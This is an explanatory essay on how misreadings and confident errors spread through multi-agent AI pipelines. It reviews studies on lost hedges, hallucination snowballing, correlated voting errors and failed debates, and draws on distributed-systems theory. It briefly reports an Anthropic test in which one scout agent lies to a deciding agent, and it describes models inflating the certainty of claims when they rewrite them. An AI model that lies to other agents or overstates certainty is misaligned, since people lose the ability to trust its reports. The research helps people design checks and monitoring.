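An agent can reduce misinterpretation by passing on the original words along with its own reading, clearly marked as such. If the planner had sent "delivery by Friday" together with "I take this to mean arrival on site", the search agent would have known which date to check. If the planner's reading was wrong, a later agent with access to the repair schedule could still have compared that reading with the buyer's words.

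## How a confident error spreads and becomes harder to see

An agent that shortens such a message may drop "I take this to mean" and keep "arrival on site", so a guess reads like a fact.

As a statement passes through a pipeline, its truth, the confidence its wording expresses, and how easily someone can check it can change separately. Suppose the search agent writes that supplier B's valves "may arrive on Thursday, going by last year's shipping table". The date is wrong, but the agent has expressed doubt and named a source that others can look up. The comparison agent then shortens this to "B's valves arrive on Thursday". The date is just as wrong, but the statement is now a confident error with no source. If a summary then describes B as "the cheapest option, with a day to spare", the date is missing too, and a checker would first have to work out which arrival date leaves a day to spare.

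Agents could drop the hedge and the source from a correct date in the same way. That would do no harm, so a company that tested only whether its agents' statements were true wouldn't notice the omissions until a date was wrong.

### Losing hedges and sources

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of rewritten sentences differed in certainty from the original. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

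When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round.

Larger models were only sometimes better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the two hardly differed on radiology reports. When models were also told to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty, about 40% of rewrites still changed it, though increases and decreases were about equally common. A language model produced these rates by comparing pairs of sentences. People who made the same comparisons agreed with one another only weakly, so the tendency to increase certainty is more reliable than the exact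 figures.

Retelling by AI models can make a text more or less confident. *Lost Before Translation* followed texts through chains of AI retellings and found that they converged on moderate confidence, whether they started out more certain or less. The main story survived, but evidence, hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. A missing attribution may be especially serious for anyone checking the result, because they don't know which source to consult.

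Some handoffs leave no room for doubt. The field "meets_deadline" takes only true or false, so a search agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both write "true". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where later agents trust an uncertain decision because it arrives in a tidy, valid format.

Adding a confidence score helps only if the score stays attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out that a value can be passed between agents without its link to what it qualifies. A "0.9" next to supplier B might refer to the price, the date or both. The uncertainty signal can also fade when a coordinating agent relays another agent's reply, which *Lost in Communication* calls vanishing uncertainty. A score would not have exposed the original misreading of "delivery",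 because the search agent had no uncertainty to report.

### From a wrong figure to an approved report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong figures through a pipeline of four agents that wrote financial reports. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into 300–500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's output, so none could consult the filings.

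Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The Researcher reports $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report as a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The Analyst's arithmetic may be correct, but the report now contains a wrong total, a wrong trend and an explanation for a rise that didn't happen.

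For the experiment, a program changed 346 figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, two or three per question. It moved amounts up or down by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values. The table gives the share of the 346 errors that each checker detected.

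| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the judge's decline came when the Analyst and the Writer reworked the figures. The Reviewer changed little, and its approval added no information about whether the figures were right.

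The judge's scores are hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar don't report how often it flagged correct figures. A judge that flagged half of all figures at random would detect about 50% of the errors.

The decline may also be partly harmless, because some wrong figures disappear before the final report. In a later experiment with the same four roles but a different model, only 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final report. If that share also held here, about 210 errors remained for the judge to find, and its 176 detections could cover as many as 84% of them. But a report can still be wrong after the figure is gone, for example if it leaves out the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise.

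A better judge helps up to a point. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's output to several models, and detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5 397B. Wrong percentages were generally easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high can look normal for a company of Boeing's size. Newer models may detect more contradictions between figures, but if a wrong figure is consistent with everything the judge can see, the judge has no basis for flagging it.

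### Checking at the end or along the way

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. The first had no checks, the second used the number matcher once, after the Reviewer, and the third used it at every handoff and passed a note with the correct figure to the next agent.

| | No checks | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
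| Reports free of the planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison understates what a final check could do, because no agent was left to correct the errors it flagged. In the first experiment, the matcher still detected 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, so a final check that could send the report back might have removed many of them. The results of the handoff checks show that correcting a figure before other agents build on it works well when the correct figure is available.

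The quality scores moved in the wrong direction because the evaluator judged internal consistency and didn't have the correct figures. In 87 of the 266 cases that the handoff checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the correct one. This left a gap in the report, whereas a report that presented a false figure smoothly could score well.

### Why more errors survived than the model predicted

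Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for how many errors survive. If s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub> are the chances that an error escapes the first, second and third handoff checks, then

P(survival) = s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × s<sub>3</sub> = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but 16.2% survived in the experiment. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the checks missed because an agent had rounded a figure or written it in different units. However, the three escape rates already include such misses.

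The larger problem is that multiplying the rates is valid only if s<sub>2</sub> is the rate among errors that escaped the first check, and s<sub>3</sub> the rate among those that escaped the first two. But Singh and Pawar calculated all three rates as shares of the original 346 errors.

In their results, the first check flagged 261 errors and missed 85. All three together flagged 266, so the second and third checks found only five of those 85. If the first check missed an error, there was a 94% chance that the other two would also miss it, whereas the formula assumes 43%. All the checks used the same matching rules, so if one couldn't read the form a figure was written in, the others would probably miss it too.

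23.1% of the errors escaped every check. Fewer survived, because the agents left out some figures as they rewrote the text. If the unflagged errors dropped out at the same rate as errors in the pipeline without checks, about 14% of the original errors would remain (0.231 × 0.607). Flagged figures that the next agent failed to correct could account for the other two percentage points.

The same way of counting exaggerates how hard an error is to find once it is part of a narrative. The third check flagged 10.7% of the original errors, and Singh and Pawar conclude that nearly 90% had become unrecoverable by that stage. But most of the wrong figures were no longer in the text:

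| Output checked | Flagged, as a share of all 346 | Wrong figures still in the text | Flagged, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column assumes that every flagged figure was still in the text. If so, errors became harder to find once the Writer turned them into prose, but the calculation step made little difference.

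The table also complicates the advice to invest in the first check before the others. After that check, the Analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the wrong figures, although the check had flagged more than that. The second check found few new errors and mostly repeated corrections that the Analyst had not made, and the share then fell to 24.6%. No version of the pipeline used the first check alone, so it is unclear how much it would achieve without the second.

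### What the checker knew

In the first experiment, the number matcher had access to the benchmark's correct answers, supporting passages from the filings, and the Researcher's output before the program changed it. The handoff checks also compared figures with reference values, allowing a difference of 2%. This comparison didn't require judging whether a figure was plausible, and only one of the checks' 266 interventions rejected a correct figure.

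If the Researcher in a deployed pipeline misreads a filing, the pipeline has no correct version of the figure to compare it with. The company may still have the filing, but a checker would have to repeat the Researcher's job of finding the right line for the right year. A second agent could try, though it might misread the same line. The 16.2% is therefore what early checks can achieve when the correct answers are available, and a company without those answers should expect more errors to survive.

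Matching numbers would not have caught the misread deadline either. The supplier's record gives Friday as B's dispatch date. If the search agent had reported "delivery: Friday", the matcher would have found the same day in both places and passed the report.

The planted errors were also unusual. Singh and Pawar didn't test changes below 5%, which would be harder for a matcher with a 2% tolerance to catch. A randomly altered figure may also contradict others in the same text, for example when revenue minus costs no longer equals gross profit. That gives a judge a clue that a natural mistake might not. Both pipelines used small models that are now old, and each was a single chain of agents that couldn't return to the source. Stronger agents with access to the filings could well correct more errors.

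### When later agents correct an error

Later agents can correct an error if they have something to compare it with. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all earlier answers, and could draw on what it had learned in training. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse.

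In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims (0 is best) fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted true claims or wrongly changed them.

Some of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Both scores are better than the 0.418 it averaged when it went first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped, but only slightly more than half as much as the original comparison suggests.

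The damage also depends on how many agents receive the error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answered questions from Wikipedia articles. A factual error in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2–4 points when only one agent received it. Agents that have all read the same false statement can easily agree on it, but an agent that hasn't read it may still contradict it.

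Yu and colleagues also developed a method called REPA, which predicts how far an error will spread from how each agent responds to it. They run a workflow twice, once clean and once with a planted error, and have a language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. For each agent, REPA then estimates

x<sub>out</sub> = M A f

Here f lists the changes in what the agent receives, A describes how these change its full input, and M describes how that input changes its output. A and M are matrices because there are several types of error, and one type in the input can lead to another in the output.

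With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose 80% of a distortion in the search agent's answer reaches the comparison agent's input, and half of that, or 40% of the original distortion, reaches its output. If the purchasing agent passes on 90% of what it receives, 36% of the original distortion reaches the order. If the purchasing agent also reads the search agent's answer directly, and that route carries another 30% to the order, REPA adds the two and predicts 66%. The formula in *The Hallucination Snowball* cannot represent a second route.

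REPA was good at predicting which conditions would let errors spread furthest. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final change directly from the initial one. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 against 0.25–0.26. REPA is therefore useful for comparing designs before deployment, but a company can't use it to check whether a live order contains an error, because there is no clean run to compare the order with.

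### When repetition and authority spread an error

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a false claim rather like an infection. Suppose an agent reads messages from k others that have accepted the claim, and each message has a chance β of persuading it. If these chances are independent, the agent accepts the claim in the next round with probability

1 − (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>

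For frameworks in which all the agents talk to one another, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the chance that one message persuades an agent, at 0.37. Three messages then have a 75% chance of persuading it, even if all three repeat the same original mistake. An agent that has accepted the claim drops it with probability δ in each round, and the estimates of δ were at most 2.5%.

A claim that few agents hold should initially spread if

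β × ρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius ρ(A) reflects how strongly messages circulate through the network. For four agents that all read one another's messages, it is 3, so the left side is 1.11 and far exceeds δ. In a one-way pipeline like the valve order, no message comes back, so ρ(A) is zero. The condition is therefore not met, even though an error can travel from the first agent to the last, so it is a poor test of whether such a pipeline is safe.

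Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, including those whose role was to review the work. The notice's authority as an instruction probably mattered a great deal. In a separate test, a bare false claim in an ordinary message seldom affected the final result, although in one setting it did so in 46.7% of runs. The two tests used different tasks and claims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

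Where a false claim started also affected how far it spread. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When it started with an ordinary worker, infection rates were only 9.7% and 15.9%, because the claim could spread only if the coordinator accepted it.

The later an error is corrected, the more work there also is to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2 of a workflow, one round of messages already contained the error. By step 6, an average of 3.9 rounds did. These counts measure how much faulty text had built up and don't show that agents became more resistant to correction.

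## Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

In five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, every agent ended up relying on the same outdated notice. Someone who didn't know about the notice could easily have taken the agents' agreement as a sign that they were right.

Agents can agree without understanding each other, like the two people in the map task who both said "a vast meadow" but meant different meadows. They can also understand each other and still be wrong, for example if they all wrongly take "delivery" to mean dispatch. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of understanding or correctness, but it is tempting to rely on because a program can easily check whether two answers match.

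### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues had groups of agents, typically three, five or seven, write code or answer questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. In the usual format, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, it saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations, and could change its answer. A debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

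The researchers built a taxonomy of errors from these 3,211 debates. They chose six broad categories in advance, including reasoning, consensus and recovery from errors. A language model then summarised what went wrong in each debate and proposed more detailed labels. The researchers grouped the labels that fitted none of the categories to look for kinds of failure they had missed.

To test the taxonomy, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of its detailed labels. They then applied the taxonomy, and the automatic labels matched their final ones fairly closely, with an F1 score of 0.84 for the detailed labels (1 would be a perfect match).

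These labels explain failure only if successful debates lack the same errors. Pitre and colleagues therefore had a model look for errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcomes, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstood task | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
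| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means agents agreed without checking the answer. Persistent wrong framing means they kept to a mistaken interpretation after someone offered a correction or an alternative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the main difference seems to be whether the agents recovered from them.

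The gaps in the last three rows are probably exaggerated. The model that labelled the failed debates had access to their outcome, which showed that the agents had settled on something wrong. Part of the association is also true by definition, because a group that never gives up a wrong interpretation will seldom reach the right answer.

Discussion tended to preserve the majority's initial answer. A correct first-round majority led to a correct final answer 91% of the time, but a wrong one stayed wrong 66% of the time. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but it did increase the share of debates in which an agent started with the right answer and the group overrode it, from 11.4% to 17.7%.

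Giving agents better evidence helped much more than adding agents. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

The agents' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right as they talked. On average, it rose by 5.5 points to 93.1 in debates that ended correctly, and by 10.5 points to 89.3 in those that ended wrongly. The gap between the two therefore shrank from almost nine points to less than four. The agents ran on open models that are well behind today's best, so stronger models may recover more often.

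### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic tested newer models on "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice. Other facts, known only to individual agents, should have settled the decision in favour of the right one. Groups of four agents discussed two options in settings such as hiring or buying property, and then voted.

Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble sharing the facts and giving them enough weight. Human groups have the same trouble. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and a member with an unusual fact may not mention it or may give way once the others agree.

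Anthropic designed these tasks to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary groups go wrong. But pipelines often divide information this way. Three agents might know the suppliers' prices and dispatch dates, while only a scheduling agent knows that the repair starts on Saturday. If the scheduling agent doesn't mention that date, or the others dismiss it, the group could choose supplier B by three votes to one.

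### What voting can remove

Agents that vote without talking first can't talk each other out of a correct answer. If each of three agents errs 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose the agents often err for the same reason. In 8% of orders, an ambiguous phrase misleads all three. In the rest, each agent makes an independent slip 2% of the time. The error rates are

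one agent: 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 ≈ 0.098

majority of three: 0.08 + 0.92 × (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³) ≈ 0.081

Individual agents are about as reliable as before, but voting now hardly helps. For a true-or-false question, the table also shows how often the majority is wrong when the vote is unanimous and when it is split.

| | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 10% | 9.8% |
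| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| The majority is wrong, given a unanimous vote | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| The majority is wrong, given a split vote | 10% | 2% |

A unanimous vote is much safer than a split one if the agents' errors are independent. With the shared misreading, it is about four times as likely to be wrong as a split vote, because the ambiguous phrase never produces a split. A company that sent only split votes to a person for review would check about 5% of its orders and miss almost 99% of the majority's errors.

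Adding voters doesn't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that share is 8%. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, if γ is the correlation between two voters' errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

The correlation in the example is about 0.8, so the three agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. This equivalent number describes how much the vote share varies by chance, so it can't be used to look up an error rate.

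### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random cases.

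Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification, which other researchers had already used, to remove ambiguities, and they didn't blame it for the errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The programmers had never discussed the task but found the same parts difficult, so even a clear instruction doesn't make errors independent.

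*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. In the most common shared mistake, agents drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. A rarer shared mistake came instead from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

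Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more plausible, but it makes voting less reliable whatever the cause. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading every agent could therefore reduce the number of errors but make a larger share of the remaining ones unanimous.

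A vote among agents can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

Other tasks show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models judging other models' answers was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

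### The case for redundancy

Voting works well against random errors. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) build a system around it in *The Six Sigma Agent*. The system divides a job into small steps, each with one right answer. Five agents, which can run on different models, carry out each step and vote. If the vote is close, the system adds agents, up to 13. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each agent errs 5% of the time, the error rate falls to about 0.12% with five agents and 3.4 per million with 13.

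They derive both figures from the formula for independent errors, so these are predictions rather than counts of observed mistakes. They also give a formula for correlated errors, where p is one agent's error rate and ρ is the correlation:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × (rate if independent) + ρ × p

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different families of models. With that value, their formula gives an error rate of at least 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, more than a thousand times their target. By the same formula, meeting the target requires a correlation below 0.00007, yet they conclude that the design could tolerate about 0.99.

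Even so, for many businesses, cutting errors from 5% to 0.4% would be well worth the cost of a few extra agents. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that voting failed in their tests when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that no agent had.

The missile programs also failed less often with voting, despite their shared faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average of about 700 failures per million cases for a single program and 40 for three programs voting. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the average to about 1.5, so it helped a lot but much less than the theory predicted.

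Ron and colleagues found that having AI-written programs vote in groups of three reduced the average from 387 failures per million cases to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173. Voting was therefore most useful for overruling one unusually bad program and less useful against faults that many programs shared.

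Mixing models makes voting more effective. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 precisely worded problems. Groups of three programs from more than one model gained 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have added, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. Varying the prompts made little difference. No combination beat the best single model, so a company should test that model alone before paying for several.

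*Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of related models one joint vote, so that a large family can't outvote the rest by repeating the same mistake. Varying the agents' inputs can also make a vote more accurate, even when every agent runs on the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used the same model but were given different examples or surrounding material. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

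### Using disagreement as a warning

When a question has one right answer and two agents give different ones, at least one of them is wrong, and you can tell this without knowing the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected itself if they differed by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Neither system determined which program was right. Similarly, when agents in a purchasing pipeline disagree, the pipeline can hold the order until the buyer answers a question.

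Stopping is especially sensible when the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose a buyer uses "delivery" to mean arrival, but each of five agents has an independent 70% chance of reading it as dispatch. A majority vote would choose the wrong reading 84% of the time, which is worse than relying on one agent. But the agents would disagree 83% of the time, and any disagreement would show that the word had two readings.

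Disagreement between agents can't reveal a misunderstanding if they all misread a phrase the same way. Shared misreadings are more likely when the agents are copies of one model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

Someone also has to act on the disagreement. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions from the overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The lies eventually contradicted other scouts' reports, so the agent could in principle have worked out which scout to ignore. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

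### When agreement means something

Agreement is better evidence when agents reach it separately. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the answer was right 82.1% of the time when all the agents agreed in the first round, before seeing one another's answers, but only 46.4% of the time when the debate went on longer. Part of this difference must come from easier questions, which agents are more likely to get right at once. But a monitor should record each agent's first answer, because the final answers may agree only because of the discussion.

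Agreement is also weaker evidence when a question has few possible answers. If two agents both get a true-or-false question wrong, they will always agree. An arrival date could be wrong in many different ways, so two agents working out the same date is stronger evidence, particularly if one used the supplier's records and the other used the carrier's timetable.

The agents' agreement on an arrival date doesn't show whether the buyer's deadline was for arrival or dispatch. Their agreement on that question is informative only if at least one of them has consulted a relevant source, such as the repair schedule or the buyer.

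## What distributed systems teach about silent faults

Engineers have worked since at least the 1970s on distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate by exchanging messages and any of them may fail. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of agents resemble such systems because each agent sees only part of the whole, relies on messages from the others, works at the same time as they do, and can fail. When the researchers had teams of up to five agents write programs, the speedup from adding agents generally stayed within the limit set by Amdahl's law for computers, which depends on how much of a job can run in parallel.

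That experiment concerned speed, where the comparison is easiest. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that it fits less well elsewhere, because agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, and they can fail by getting the meaning wrong.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that people often use interchangeably. A failure occurs when a system does not deliver correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error.

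In the valve order, the fault is the search agent's misreading of "delivery", the error is the entry "meets_deadline: true" for supplier B, and the failure is the late valves. The search agent failed as soon as it sent that entry, but for the pipeline the entry was still an internal error, which a monitor could have found before the purchase. In the near miss where B cost more than A, the same error caused no failure.

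A fail-stop component fails only by crashing, so it never sends a wrong answer. A component with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending conflicting answers to different partners.

In this vocabulary, a "silent failure" means a component produces no output. In a silent misunderstanding, by contrast, the output arrives on time and looks normal. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignaled content failure.

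### Timeouts and acknowledgements

The usual way to detect a crash is a timeout. The sender starts a clock when it makes a request and tries again if no answer arrives within, say, 30 seconds. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) points out that the receiver may not have crashed, since its answer could be late or lost. The retry may then cause it to carry out the same request twice.

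A planner that stops waiting for its purchasing agent to reply and resends the order could end up with 1,000 valves. Programmers commonly prevent this by numbering requests so that the receiver can discard a repeat. The same method works for agents if the harness attaches the number. But if the planner rewords the request and it gets a new number, the purchasing agent may well treat it as a second order.

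Timeouts are useless against misreadings, because an agent that misreads a request can answer as quickly as one that understands it.

Acknowledgements tell the sender a little more. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement called "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message. Saltzer and colleagues report that this was never very helpful to applications, because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could report that, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't". Even that reply would not have helped the planner. The search agent had filtered the suppliers by what it took the deadline to be, so it could truthfully have answered "I did it".

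### Two generals and common knowledge

A well-known puzzle shows how little certainty acknowledgements can provide. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit it to Jim Gray. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and B sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and without it A won't attack. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived.

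No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose a plan worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it could work. That number can't be zero, because B would never hear of the attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest possible.

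Halpern and Moses explain this with levels of knowledge. Let Eφ mean that everyone in a group knows the fact φ, and E²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it. A fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if this holds at every level:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ, and so on without end

Each message that arrives adds at most one level. The generals need all of them, so they never get there.

The levels can make a practical difference. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both say no at the same time. Alice realises that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so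 she must be muddy. The announcement helped even though it told neither child anything new about the mud, and telling each of them in private would not have helped.

Similarly, a company could put the buyer's repair date into every agent's context without any agent knowing that the others have it. The comparison agent would then have less reason to trust "meets_deadline: true" than if it knew the search agent had seen the date.

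Most pipelines don't need common knowledge, though. The generals need it because they must be certain that they will act together. To find the right valves, the search agent only has to know that the buyer meant arrival. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of shared knowledge that real systems can achieve, such as the kind agents need to act within a fixed time of each other.

The more serious problem for agents is that an acknowledgement confirms only that the words arrived. If the search agent confirms that it received "delivery by Friday", the planner still doesn't know whether the search agent took "delivery" to mean arrival or dispatch. Further acknowledgements would tell each agent more about what the other knows of the message's receipt, but they wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. Halpern and Moses mention that someone who uses a phrase like "the president" assumes it is already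 common knowledge who that is.

Some such shared meanings come from belonging to a community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means. Computers get theirs from information that designers install before a machine joins the system. A company could likewise tell every agent in advance that "delivery" means arrival on site, but this prevents misunderstandings only about words that someone thought to define.

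Sometimes the agents already have enough information between them. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything the members know would know it. If a scheduling agent knows that the repair starts on Saturday and the search agent knows that B's valves arrive on Tuesday, the group has distributed knowledge that B is too late, even if no single agent has worked it out. Exchanging messages may not be enough for any of them to do so. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents passed on the right information but systematically failed to combine it into the right answer.

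### Checksums and the end-to-end argument

A checksum is a number calculated from data so that most changes to the data also change the number. A simple one multiplies the first value by 1 and the second by 2, then adds the results. The values 3 and 7 give 17, or 13 if they are swapped. If a receiver repeats the calculation and gets a different number, something has changed.

Saltzer and colleagues describe how such checks missed a fault at MIT. Gateways, computers that pass data from one network to the next, connected several local networks. Each hop between gateways had its own checksum, so programmers assumed that the whole route was reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data inside its own memory. The checksums covered the data only while it travelled between gateways, so they didn't detect the damage. The fault corrupted parts of an operating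 system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

The valve order went wrong in a similar place. Every message was well formed when sent and when received, but the meaning changed inside the search agent.

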